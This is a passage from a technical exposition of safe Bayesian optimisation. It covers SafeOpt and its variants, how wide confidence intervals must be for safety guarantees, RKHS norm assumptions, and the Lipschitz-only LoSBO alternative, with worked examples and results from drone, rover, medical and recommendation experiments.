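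SafeOpt tries action −0.6 next because its predicted interval is 1.61 wide, compared with 1.08 for action 0.8. If it stopped now, it would recommend action 0.2, which has the highest lower bound, 0.81. SafeOpt has never tried this action, but the bound is high because the action lies between two good measurements. Safe-UCB would have made the same choices so far. The two rules differ only when actions at the edge of the safe set are predicted to perform poorly.

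### What the theorem guarantees

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt is safe at every step and, after a finite number of steps, recommends an action within $\varepsilon$ of the best one that any agent could certify as safe from the seed. They assume that the seed is safe, that $L$ is a valid Lipschitz constant, that the noise is bounded, and that the designers know a limit on the function's complexity relative to the kernel, from which they can calculate a large enough $\beta$.

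The safety half holds because, if all the intervals contain the true values and $L$ is valid, every action in the safe set is safe, and the agent only tries actions from that set. The other half follows from what happens while the safe set is not growing. The sets of expanders and potential maximisers can then only shrink, and the agent keeps measuring the most uncertain action in them, so all their intervals eventually become narrower than $\varepsilon$. By then, either the next measurement expands the safe set or the agent has already certified everything it can reach. There are finitely many actions, so the safe set can only expand finitely often.

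The proof gives a number of steps $t^*$ that is certainly enough, namely the smallest one with

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C\,(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma_n^{-2})}.$$

Here $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of actions reachable from the seed with perfect measurements, and $\gamma$ is the information gain, the most that a given number of measurements can reveal about the function. This limit is far too pessimistic to use for planning. With 2,500 reachable actions and both the noise standard deviation and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, $t^*$ would exceed 430,000 even if $\beta^2\gamma$ were only 1, whereas the experiments used 100 to 300 steps.

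The guarantee covers only the best reachable action because unsafe actions may separate the seed from the best action overall, as a steep ridge can for the rover. Safe actions with low values can block the path too. If actions are 0.2 apart, $L$ is 1.5, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $h$ is 0, an action needs a value of at least 0.4 to certify its neighbour, because the value may drop by 0.3 between them and the error adds 0.1. The search therefore can't cross a long stretch of actions with a value of 0.3, even though they are all safe. More precise measurements and a finer grid help it cross such a stretch, but not a wide band of unsafe actions. To explore beyond that band, the designers would have to supply another safe seed on the far side.

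### The 2015 experiments

In the first of three tests, Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB and GP-UCB on 100 random functions, drawn from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel over a 50 by 50 grid. They ran each algorithm on each function from 100 random safe seeds, for 100 steps per run. SafeOpt came closer to the best safely reachable value than Safe-UCB on average, because Safe-UCB sometimes ignored poor actions at the edge and settled on a local optimum. GP-UCB could cross unsafe regions, so it found values above the best safely reachable one, but a number of its trials were unsafe. The two safe algorithms very rarely went below the threshold. The functions came from the prior that the algorithms assumed, so the test confirms the theory but cannot show what happens when the prior is wrong.

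The second experiment used MovieLens, a dataset of ratings that 943 people gave to 1,682 films. An action was a recommendation, and it was safe if the user's rating was at least the average of all ratings. The algorithms could recommend only films that the user had rated, so that the dataset could supply the outcome. One user's seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which they had given 5 out of 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user rated above the threshold. GP-UCB varied its recommendations more, and the user rated its fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, below the threshold. Over 300 steps, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely made unsafe recommendations. GP-UCB covered practically all the reachable films, but this lowered the average rating of its recommendations.

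The third experiment used the recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries. An action was a choice of electrode positions, described by four numbers, and its value was the resulting muscle activity. GP-UCB soon chose unsafe stimulation. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored much of the range of reachable settings, and their choices produced a clearly better average response than GP-UCB's. However, the researchers had fitted the kernel to 351 stimulations with 126 different electrode configurations. An agent starting on a new animal would have no such data from that animal.

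SafeOpt and Safe-UCB performed similarly in both applications to real data. SafeOpt reached slightly more films, and the two methods produced very similar average muscle responses. The experiments therefore strongly support restricting trials to the safe set, but the evidence for seeking out expanders comes mainly from the tests on random functions.

### Separate functions for reward and safety

The original SafeOpt treats safety as a minimum level of reward. This suits film recommendations, but a drone can follow its course quickly and precisely while being close to losing control. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore developed SafeOpt-MC (for "multiple constraints"), which uses separate functions for performance and each safety constraint. An action must pass the test for every constraint to enter the safe set. The potential maximisers depend on the performance function and the expanders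 on the safety functions. Among these candidates, the agent tries the one with the widest interval for any of the functions. If the functions have different units, the designers have to rescale them first, or one function could dominate the choice.

In one experiment, the algorithm tuned how aggressively a drone corrected its position during a one-metre move, with a minimum level of tracking performance as the only constraint. It moved towards highly aggressive settings, which amplify measurement noise, and the drone crashed. Better predictions of tracking performance would not have helped, because good tracking was the wrong definition of safety. With an added limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's rotation, the algorithm stopped before it violated either constraint and found an improvement by increasing the damping instead.

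*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses SafeOpt-MC for wireless networks. In this setting, expanding the safe set can mean exploring regions with poorer coverage, while exploiting it can mean improving the received signal.

### Expanding first, optimising second

SafeOpt alternates between expanding the safe set and searching for the best action in it. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which separates the two. StageOpt first tries only expanders, always choosing the most uncertain one, until the safe set stops growing or a fixed number of steps has passed. It then runs GP-UCB within the safe set. This second stage follows the same rule as Safe-UCB, but it won't get stuck in a small safe set if the first stage has expanded the set enough.

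Separating the two stages also removes the need to compare uncertainty about reward with uncertainty about safety. In a medical trial, for instance, doctors could first ask a patient only about comfort and measure the treatment's benefit later. The second stage can use any standard optimisation method, including one that only needs the patient to say which of two treatments was better.

StageOpt's measured gains over SafeOpt are modest. In simulations with 30 random combinations of reward and safety functions and 10 safe seeds for each, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and reached a good action sooner. The two performed similarly when there was only one safety function.

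The researchers also used StageOpt to choose spinal cord stimulation for one tetraplegic patient, in 564 gripping trials over ten weeks. It chose no unsafe stimulation pattern, and the physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400 trials, its patterns clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one patient, with no control group. The algorithm assumes that the patient's response to each stimulation pattern does not change, so recovery during the ten weeks could account for part of the improvement.

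Expanding the safe set first can waste trials. If the best action is close to the seed, the agent still spends the first stage certifying actions it will never need.

### Choosing trials for what they reveal

SafeOpt and StageOpt both try the most uncertain candidate. But the agent's aim in expanding is to find out whether actions outside the safe set are safe, and the uncertainty of an action inside it is only an indirect guide to that. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, measure the relevant information directly. For a safe action $x$ and any other action $z$, their algorithm, ISE, calculates how much a measurement at $x$ would reduce the uncertainty about whether $z$ is safe:

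$$I(x;z) = H[z \text{ is safe}] - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H[z \text{ is safe} \mid \text{measurement } y \text{ at } x]\big].$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no question. It is one bit if both answers are equally likely and zero if the answer is certain. ISE searches over all pairs of $x$ and $z$ and tries the $x$ from the pair with the highest value. Calculating this value exactly requires an average over every possible measurement, which has no closed formula, so ISE uses a close approximation that has one.

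After the first measurement in the worked example, action 1 has a 23 per cent chance of being unsafe, or 0.77 bits of uncertainty. By the ISE formula, a measurement at action 0.4 would remove 0.38 bits of this on average, one at 0.2 would remove 0.22, and one at 0 would remove about 0.001. ISE therefore also favours the edge of the safe set, but it does not need a Lipschitz constant or a separate definition of expanders.

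ISE has the advantage of not needing a Lipschitz constant $L$. Bottero and colleagues tested StageOpt, which does need one, on a function that rises steeply on one side of the seed and flattens out just above the threshold on the other. If $L$ was too small, almost every action counted as an expander, and StageOpt wasted trials on the steep side, where safety was never in doubt. If $L$ was too large, it ran out of expanders as soon as the function came near the threshold. On 100 random functions in two dimensions, ISE expanded the safe set at least as fast as StageOpt with any of the Lipschitz constants tested. But it did only about as well as the version of StageOpt that finds expanders from the Gaussian process alone, so much of the benefit seems to come from dropping $L$.

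The information measure used by ISE helps most when some measurements are noisier than others, because it accounts for noisy measurements revealing less. SafeOpt and StageOpt use only the width of the interval. Bottero and colleagues ran simulations in nine and ten dimensions, with noise variance ten times higher in one half of the space. ISE certified actions farther from the seed and found better ones for the same number of trials.

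ISE only explores. Its successor, ISE-BO, adds max-value entropy search and at each step tries the action that reveals the most about either the safety of other actions or the best reward in the safe set. Bottero and colleagues found that ISE-BO performed about as well as SafeOpt on random functions and a simulated pendulum, and better in four and six dimensions with uneven noise. Comparing the two kinds of information works best when reward and safety have the same scale, a limitation that StageOpt avoids. Neither ISE nor ISE-BO needs a finite grid of actions, but both must search over pairs of actions at every step, which doubles the number of search dimensions.

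## How wide must the uncertainty interval be for the guarantee to hold?

SafeOpt's safety proof assumes that every confidence interval contains the true value. Whether they do depends on $\beta$, which has been 2 in the worked example so far. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), most real implementations also replace the theoretical value of $\beta$ with 2 or another constant, and so lose the guarantee.

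### Why two standard deviations are not enough

Two standard deviations give 95 per cent coverage at one action, but SafeOpt needs all the intervals to hold at once. If the intervals at 20 actions were independent, the chance that all of them held would be 36 per cent. Neighbouring actions have correlated values, so the real chance is higher, but still below 95 per cent.

The intervals must also hold at every step. If the agent measures one action repeatedly, the error of the posterior mean and the posterior standard deviation both shrink, but the ratio of the error to the standard deviation keeps fluctuating. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about sums of random errors, this ratio eventually exceeds any fixed number. If the agent never stops measuring, the true value will therefore fall outside the interval at some point, whatever constant $\beta$ the agent uses.

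Srinivas and colleagues deal with both problems by dividing the failure probability $\delta$ among all the actions and steps. If there are $|D|$ actions, and the true function really is a random draw from the Gaussian process prior, all the intervals hold at all steps with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{|D|\,\pi^2 t^2}{6\,\delta}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and the worked example's 21 actions between −2 and 2, this gives 4.4 after the first measurement and 5.9 by step 100.

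### One fixed function

This formula gives a Bayesian guarantee, which means its probability is averaged over functions drawn from the prior. But a drone has only one safety function. If that function has a sharp dip of a kind that occurs once in a thousand draws from the prior, the intervals could miss the dip every time and the guarantee would still hold.

A frequentist guarantee treats the function as fixed and unknown. The only randomness comes from measurement errors and any random choices the agent makes, and the intervals must hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every function in a stated class. Safety proofs normally use this kind of guarantee because it covers the particular machine the designers are working with.

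A frequentist bound must also account for the fact that the agent chooses its own data. The errors enter the posterior mean with the same weights as the measurements. If someone fixed the list of actions in advance, the weights would not depend on the errors, which would tend to cancel. But suppose an agent repeats an action only when the first reading was disappointing. It corrects the readings that were too low by chance and keeps the ones that were too high, so its predictions are too optimistic on average. The Bayesian formula needs no adjustment for this, because the posterior is right for a function drawn from the prior however the agent chose its actions.

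### Measuring complexity with the RKHS norm

A frequentist guarantee usually covers functions whose norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is at most a known number $B$. An RKHS is the set of functions that one can build from a given kernel.

To picture such a function, place bumps on the line of actions. Each bump has the shape of the kernel, is centred at some action $x_i$, and has a height $\alpha_i$, which can be negative. Their sum is a function $f$ with the norm

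$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i), \qquad \|f\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j)}.$$

The full space also contains the limits of such sums. With the kernel of the worked example, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1. A function that falls from 1 to −1 over a distance of 1 has a norm of at least 2.25, because building it requires tall bumps of opposite sign that largely cancel. The same fall over a distance of 0.4 gives a norm of at least 5.1.

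The norm depends on the kernel as well as the function, so a value of $B$ is meaningful only for a specified kernel. For example, the bump $e^{-x^2/2}$ has norm 1 under the squared exponential kernel with length scale 1, but its norm is 1.23 under a length scale of 0.5 and 1.89 under 1.4. For length scales of $\sqrt2$ or more, the norm is infinite because no combination of bumps that wide reproduces the narrower one exactly.

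The limit $B$ restricts the function in two ways that are easy to state. With a signal variance of 1, the function's value can never exceed $B$ in size. Its values at two actions also cannot be too far apart, as Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, show:

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le B\sqrt{k(x,x)+k(x',x')-2k(x,x')}.$$

For the squared exponential kernel with signal variance 1, the slope is therefore at most $B/\ell$. In the worked example, $B = 1.5$ gives a Lipschitz constant of 1.5.

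A random draw from the Gaussian process prior does not belong to the class. Srinivas and colleagues point out that its RKHS norm is infinite with probability 1, because it is rougher than any function in the space. On a finite list of $n$ actions the norm is finite, but it is typically about $\sqrt n$, which is 4.6 for the 21 actions here and 50 for the 50 by 50 grid in the first SafeOpt experiment. Neither guarantee therefore implies the other, and $B = 1.5$ is a much stronger assumption than the prior.

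Many proofs, including the one Vignola and colleagues published in 2026, assume that $B$ is known. Designers have to supply it, but Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe argue that nobody can currently derive it reliably from ordinary engineering knowledge. The method in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates an upper limit on $B$ from data.

### Three formulas for β

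All three bounds below have the same form. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true value $f(x)$ lies within $\beta$ posterior standard deviations of the posterior mean, at every action and every step, for every function with norm at most $B$. They use these quantities:

- $R$ limits the size of the measurement errors. An error $\varepsilon$ is $R$-sub-Gaussian if $\mathbb{E}[e^{s\varepsilon}] \le e^{s^2R^2/2}$ for every number $s$, given everything that happened before. For Gaussian errors with mean zero, $R$ is the standard deviation. For errors with mean zero that always lie between $-c$ and $c$, $R = c$ is large enough.
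- $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the designers enter into the Gaussian process, so it takes the place of $\sigma_n^2$ in the prediction formulas. It need not equal the real noise variance.
- $\gamma_n = \max \tfrac12\ln\det(I + K/\lambda)$ is the information gain from $n$ measurements, where the maximum is over all choices of $n$ actions.

In the worked example, one measurement has an information gain of 2.31. A second measurement of the same action adds only 0.34, while a measurement of a distant action adds nearly 2.31 more. For the squared exponential kernel with $d$ numbers per action, $\gamma_n$ grows no faster than $(\ln n)^{d+1}$, up to a constant. For Matérn kernels, it can grow like a power of $n$. With $k_{5/2}$ and four numbers per action, that power is 4/9, so $\gamma_n$ can grow almost as fast as $\sqrt{n}$.

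Srinivas and colleagues gave the first bound, for errors that never exceed $\sqrt\lambda$ in size. After $t-1$ measurements,

$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)}.$$

The original SafeOpt paper relies on this result. The constant 300 and the cubed logarithm come from the proof technique and make the interval very wide.

Chowdhury and Gopalan removed both:

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

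This bound also allows unbounded errors, such as Gaussian ones. It narrows the interval by a factor of roughly $\ln^{3/2} t$, and in simulations of 30,000 steps it made GP-UCB markedly more efficient. However, the theorem sets $\lambda$ to $1 + 2/T$, where $T$ is the planned number of steps. The bound also depends on $\gamma$, which is hard to compute exactly. Choosing the most uncertain action at each step yields an information gain of at least 63 per cent of $\gamma$, so one can calculate an upper limit on $\gamma$, but using this limit widens the interval further.

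The third bound replaces the maximum with the information in the actions that the agent has actually tried. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, proposed this for control engineering. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler and colleagues then took a slightly better version from results in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis:

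$$\beta_n = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I + K/\lambda\big) - 2\ln\delta}.$$

The agent has already computed the covariance matrix $K$ for its predictions. The bound holds for any positive $\lambda$ fixed in advance. The bound's one drawback is that nobody can calculate it before the run, because it depends on which actions the agent will try.

The 2021 and 2024 papers each misprint the formula. The 2021 paper omits the factor $1/\sqrt\lambda$, which makes the interval too narrow if $\lambda$ is below 1. The 2024 paper omits a square root on the determinant in its main formula, which only makes the interval wider than necessary.

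### Why such a bound holds

Write $\mathbf{f}$ for the true values at the measured actions and $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$ for the measurement errors. The error of the posterior mean then splits into two parts:

$$\mu(x) - f(x) = \underbrace{\mathbf{k}(x)^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{f} - f(x)}_{\text{error with perfect measurements}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{k}(x)^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\boldsymbol\varepsilon}_{\text{effect of noise}}.$$

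The first part would remain even if the measurements were exact, because the agent has not measured everywhere and the posterior mean is pulled towards zero. A purely geometric argument bounds this part by $B\,\sigma(x)$, which gives the term $B$ in the formula.

The noise part requires probability. Imagine a gambler who bets on each measurement error before seeing it. The gambler picks a function $g$ in advance, starts with a fortune of 1, and after $n$ measurements has

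$$M_n = \exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\frac{g(x_i)\,\varepsilon_i}{R} - \frac{g(x_i)^2}{2}\Big]\Big).$$

This fortune cannot grow on average, by the definition of $R$. That remains true if the agent picks each action after looking at all earlier measurements, because the next error still has mean zero. We can then average the fortunes of many gamblers whose functions $g$ are drawn at random from a Gaussian process with kernel $k/\lambda$. This average has a closed formula containing the determinant of $I + K/\lambda$, and it becomes very large if the errors form a pattern that resembles a feature of $f$ that is plausible under the kernel.

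A fortune that starts at 1, never becomes negative and cannot grow on average has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$. Rearranging this statement gives the square root in the third bound. The bound holds at all steps at once because the statement limits the probability of ever reaching $1/\delta$, not just of reaching it at one given step. It holds at all actions at once because the argument limits the whole vector of errors before the particular action $x$ enters through $\sigma(x)$.

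### The worked example with a valid β

The agent has measured 1 at action 0. Let $B = 1.5$, $R = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.01$. With a single measurement, $K/\lambda$ is just the number 100, so

$$\beta = 1.5 + \frac{0.1}{0.1}\sqrt{\ln 101 - 2\ln 0.01} = 1.5 + \sqrt{4.62 + 9.21} = 5.2.$$

The agent can now certify actions only up to 0.16 from action 0, compared with 0.46 before. The other formulas give the following results, with $\delta = 0.01$ in every row except the first:

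| Interval | β | Lower bound at action 0 | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Function drawn from the prior, 21 actions | 4.4 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Fixed function, constant of 300 | about 450 | −44 | none |
| Fixed function, λ close to 1 | 1.8 | −0.80 | none |
| Fixed function, computable form | 5.2 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Under the bound with the constant of 300, the agent cannot confirm that action 0 is safe, although it has just measured a value of 1 there. Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula gives a small $\beta$, but it fails because, with $\lambda$ close to 1, the Gaussian process treats an accurate measurement as a very noisy one. The posterior mean at action 0 is therefore only 0.5, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.71. Values of $\beta$ are thus comparable only if they use the same $\lambda$. In the computable form, raising $\lambda$ from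 0.01 to 0.05 reduces $\beta$ to 3.1 and increases the certified distance to 0.22, with the same guarantee.

The guarantee slows exploration. If the agent (with $\lambda = 0.01$ again) next tries action 0.16 and measures 0.98, it can certify actions up to about 0.32. With $\beta = 2$, it could certify actions up to 0.88 after two similar measurements.

If its possible actions are 0.2 apart, exploration stops, because the nearest untried action is just beyond the certified distance. Repeating action 0 doesn't help, because each repetition also makes $\beta$ a little larger. Even if the measurements keep averaging 1, the certified distance never exceeds 0.18. Fiedler and colleagues warn in the 2024 paper that conservative bounds can "completely prevent exploration" in this way.

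The problem arises partly because the agent certifies each action using only that action's own lower bound. The lower bound at action 0 is 0.47, and $B = 1.5$ limits the slope to 1.5, so the original SafeOpt rule would certify every action within 0.31 of 0, including −0.2 and 0.2. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* uses this idea, but replaces the separate Lipschitz constant with the limit on differences that follows from the norm. An agent that already assumes $B$ therefore needs no further assumption to certify these extra actions.

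Srinivas and colleagues found that GP-UCB performed better in their simulations with a smaller $\beta$, which they obtained by dividing the squared width from their Bayesian formula by 5. An interval that is too narrow only makes GP-UCB lose some reward, but it can make a safe learner try an unsafe action.

### How much narrower can the interval be?

Designers who know a strict limit on the measurement error can do much better. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, derive the narrowest interval that is possible if the norm is at most $B$ and no error exceeds a known size $\bar w$. For $n$ measurements and any positive $\lambda$, a valid width is

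$$\beta = \sqrt{B^2 + \frac{n\,\bar w^2}{\lambda} - \mathbf{y}^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}}.$$

The last term narrows the interval because fitting the measurements uses up part of the function's permitted norm. The method gets the narrowest interval by choosing the noise parameters (in general, one per measurement) separately for each action it evaluates. The result holds with certainty instead of probability $1-\delta$, even if the errors are biased or correlated.

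With $\bar w = 0.1$ in the worked example, the best $\lambda$ at the edge of the certified region is 0.04, $\beta$ is 1.24, and the agent can certify actions up to 0.67 away. That is more than four times the distance under the computable bound, and farther than an interval of two standard deviations allowed. Even with $\bar w = 0.3$, the distance is 0.50. Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 exceed 0.3 only about once in 370 measurements, so the general bound is clearly wider than necessary when there is so little data. The advantage shrinks as data accumulate, because errors that might all have the same sign cannot be assumed to average out. With $\bar w = 0.1$, if ten measurements of action 0 all return 1, the true value could still be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1.

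Lahr and colleagues compared their interval with earlier ones for bounded errors in a simulation of a drone in gusty wind. They scored width on a scale where 0 is the narrowest possible interval. With the drone's acceleration recorded at 100 points, their method averaged 0.00, an earlier method that also optimises its interval 0.22, and a simpler one 0.70. But their method took 1.46 seconds on average, compared with 0.02 seconds for the earlier optimised method.

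There is less room for improvement when measurement errors have no strict limit. If the actions are fixed in advance, a width that grows only logarithmically with the number of measurements is enough for many kernels. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, settled whether $\beta$ has to grow with $\sqrt{\gamma_n}$ when the agent chooses its own data, which had been an open question since 2021. They constructed a kernel and a rule for choosing actions under which the prediction error at one particular action reaches the order of $B + (R/\sqrt\lambda)\sqrt{\gamma_n}$ posterior standard deviations more than half the time. No formula that is valid for every kernel can therefore improve on the existing bounds by more than a constant factor in such cases. However, they built their kernel for the proof, and it is still unknown whether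 a narrower interval would suffice for the squared exponential and Matérn kernels.

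## What happens when the assumptions are wrong?

The safety proofs assume that β comes from a valid formula, that the safety function's norm is at most $B$, that the kernel suits the function, and that the measurement errors stay within their limit. If one of these assumptions is false, the calculation still returns narrow intervals, so the first warning may be an unsafe trial. Fiedler and colleagues measured how often this happens in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*.

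### Running SafeOpt with β = 2

The first experiment tested the interval alone, using 100 random functions with norm 10 under a squared exponential kernel. Each function had 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements. Each posterior was computed with the correct kernel, and the interval with β = 2 failed if it did not contain the whole function. On average, it failed on 2,727 of a function's 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, which is close to the largest possible value for that average. The interval must therefore have failed on nearly every data set for some functions and on almost none for others, and designers cannot tell in advance which kind of function they have.

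Not every broken bound endangers the agent. The measurements came from actions between 0 and 1, but the check covered actions from −2 to 2. Far from the data, the interval for the function's value is also −2 to 2, while a function with norm 10 can reach values as large as 10. Many of the violations may therefore be at actions a safe learner would not try.

The second test ran SafeOpt itself. Fiedler and colleagues set the safety threshold a little below each function's average value and used the true function's Lipschitz constant with a 10 per cent margin. They ran the algorithm 10,000 times per function, first with β = 2 and then with the computable formula for β, using three values of $B$. The true norm was 10, and δ was 0.01.

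| Setting | Runs with an unsafe trial (average) | Runs with an unsafe trial (worst function) | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula, B = 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, B = 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance is 0 for an action at the threshold and 100 per cent for the best action. On the worst function, SafeOpt with β = 2 made an unsafe choice in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. It made no unsafe choices with the formula and the true norm, but with an assumed norm of $B = 2.5$ it made one in 1,338 runs. The average failure rate across functions for $B = 2.5$ is below the permitted 1 per cent, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and the rate for the worst function was about 13 times that limit.

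The lower rows show how safety can limit exploration. Even with $B$ set to exactly the right norm, the agent never started exploring in almost a third of the runs. Doubling $B$ as a precaution raised this to two thirds.

### Why nobody can tune β first

Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a β for which the safety guarantee holds. Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 for their drone, as did Turchetta and colleagues for the rover, and later robotics studies used 3 or 4. These choices often worked, and several of the studies report success on real robots.

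β is supposed to prevent even the first failure, so engineers can't tune it by adjusting it until the failures stop, as they could in most of machine learning. A few test runs without an unsafe trial are also weak evidence that a value of β is safe. A value that leads to an unsafe trial in 4 per cent of runs will still get through ten runs without one about two times in three.

For the same reason, Fiedler and colleagues decline to compare their version's performance with that of tuned versions. An algorithm that needs a tuning phase solves a different problem, in which some failures are acceptable. If a crash only ruins an experimental run, they recommend methods that allow for crashes and explore more aggressively.

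### Why nobody knows the norm

Using the valid formula moves the difficulty to $B$. Mathematicians have many ways to write the RKHS norm, and Fiedler and colleagues went through them looking for one that would turn an engineer's knowledge into a number. Some define the norm through the function's exact values on ever finer grids. These need the function that the agent is trying to learn, and on any finite grid they generally give only a lower limit. Others give a good feeling for what the norm penalises but no way to bound it. For a kernel that depends only on the distance between actions, for instance, the norm of a function of one variable is

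$$\|f\|_k^2 = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int \frac{|\hat f(\omega)|^2}{\hat k(\omega)}\,d\omega,$$

where $\hat f$ and $\hat k$ are the Fourier transforms, which split $f$ and $k$ into waves of different frequencies $\omega$. For the squared exponential kernel, $\hat k$ shrinks extremely fast as the frequency rises, so even a faint fast ripple contributes a great deal.

The worked example, with length scale 1, shows how poorly a bound on the norm matches what engineers know in practice. The ripple $0.01\,e^{-x^2/2}\cos(\omega x)$ is only a tenth as high as the standard deviation of the measurement noise. Its norm is 0.05 at $\omega = 2$ but 21 at $\omega = 4$, which is fourteen times the limit $B = 1.5$ assumed earlier. No engineer could tell from experience whether a safety function contains such a ripple, and no realistic number of measurements would reveal it. The ripple at $\omega = 4$ hardly affects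 safety, but it makes the assumption behind the guarantee false.

Choosing a very large $B$ doesn't solve the problem either. The table shows how quickly exploration stops as $B$ grows, and without a sense of the scale of $B$, nobody can tell which values count as very large.

### Certifying from a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), keeps the expanders, the potential maximisers and the rule for choosing among them. It changes only the way an action enters the safe set. If the agent has tried $x_t$ and measured $y_t$, it certifies every action $x$ for which

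$$y_t - E - L\,d(x_t,x) \ge h,$$

where $E$ is a known limit on the measurement error and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. This is the rule the rover used at the start, before any Gaussian process came in.

The proof takes one line. The measurement is $y_t = f(x_t) + \varepsilon_t$ with $|\varepsilon_t| \le E$, so

$$f(x) \;\ge\; f(x_t) - L\,d(x_t,x) \;=\; y_t - \varepsilon_t - L\,d(x_t,x) \;\ge\; y_t - E - L\,d(x_t,x) \;\ge\; h.$$

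The seed actions are safe by assumption, and the inequality ensures that every action added later is safe too. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, it is therefore certain, not just very probable, that the agent never tries an unsafe action. The proof doesn't use the kernel or β, so designers can refit the kernel during the run, or change β when exploration stalls, without risking safety.

In the worked example, with a measurement of 1 at action 0, $L = 1.5$ and $E = 0.1$, LoSBO certifies every action within 0.6 of action 0. With $E = 0.3$, this distance falls to 0.47. The valid interval for $B = 1.5$ certified actions only within 0.16, or within 0.31 when the slope was also used. LoSBO makes a weaker assumption about the function, since a norm of at most 1.5 already implies a slope of at most 1.5, but it assumes more about the noise.

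That second assumption needs care when the errors are Gaussian, because Gaussian errors have no strict limit. Only errors that make an action look too good can do harm. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and $E = 0.3$, about one measurement in 740 has an error of this kind larger than $E$, so the chance of at least one in 200 measurements is about 24 per cent. Most of these errors would not lead to an unsafe trial, but safety is no longer certain.

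On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no unsafe trials. It failed to start in 0.018 per cent of runs, compared with 30 per cent for SafeOpt with the true norm, and its final performance was 90.9 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent. It did better because it could use β = 2, an overoptimistic value that encourages exploration but can no longer cause unsafe trials. Both algorithms had one unrealistic advantage in this test, since their Lipschitz constant came from the true function, which a real designer would not know.

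SafeOpt's proof that the agent eventually finds the best reachable action does not apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly in some unusual cases, although they encountered none. Noise can also make an action just above the threshold produce a reading below it, which looks like an accident and may trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting $E$ to twice the noise limit to avoid these false alarms.

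### Is a slope limit any easier to know?

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) objects that LoSBO replaces one unknown number, the norm, with another, the Lipschitz constant. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* repeats that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm. Estimating the constant from data does not solve the problem, because the agent would need measurements from places that it does not yet know to be safe.

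In their shorter paper for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues reply that people can at least reason about a slope, and that an engineer may get a limit on it from physics or a detailed simulation, though practitioners must judge the assumption case by case. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) also says that simple physical models often provide slope limits for control systems. The ripple supports this view, because its norm is 21 but its slope is at most 0.04. An engineer who overlooked it would get $B$ badly wrong but $L$ almost right.

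Lederer and colleagues also show how to compute a slope limit from the kernel if the safety function is a random draw from the prior. In the worked example, their formula gives a limit of about 72. Their own method multiplies this limit by the tiny spacing of an imaginary grid, so the large value is harmless there. With the same limit, LoSBO could certify only actions within about 0.012 of action 0.

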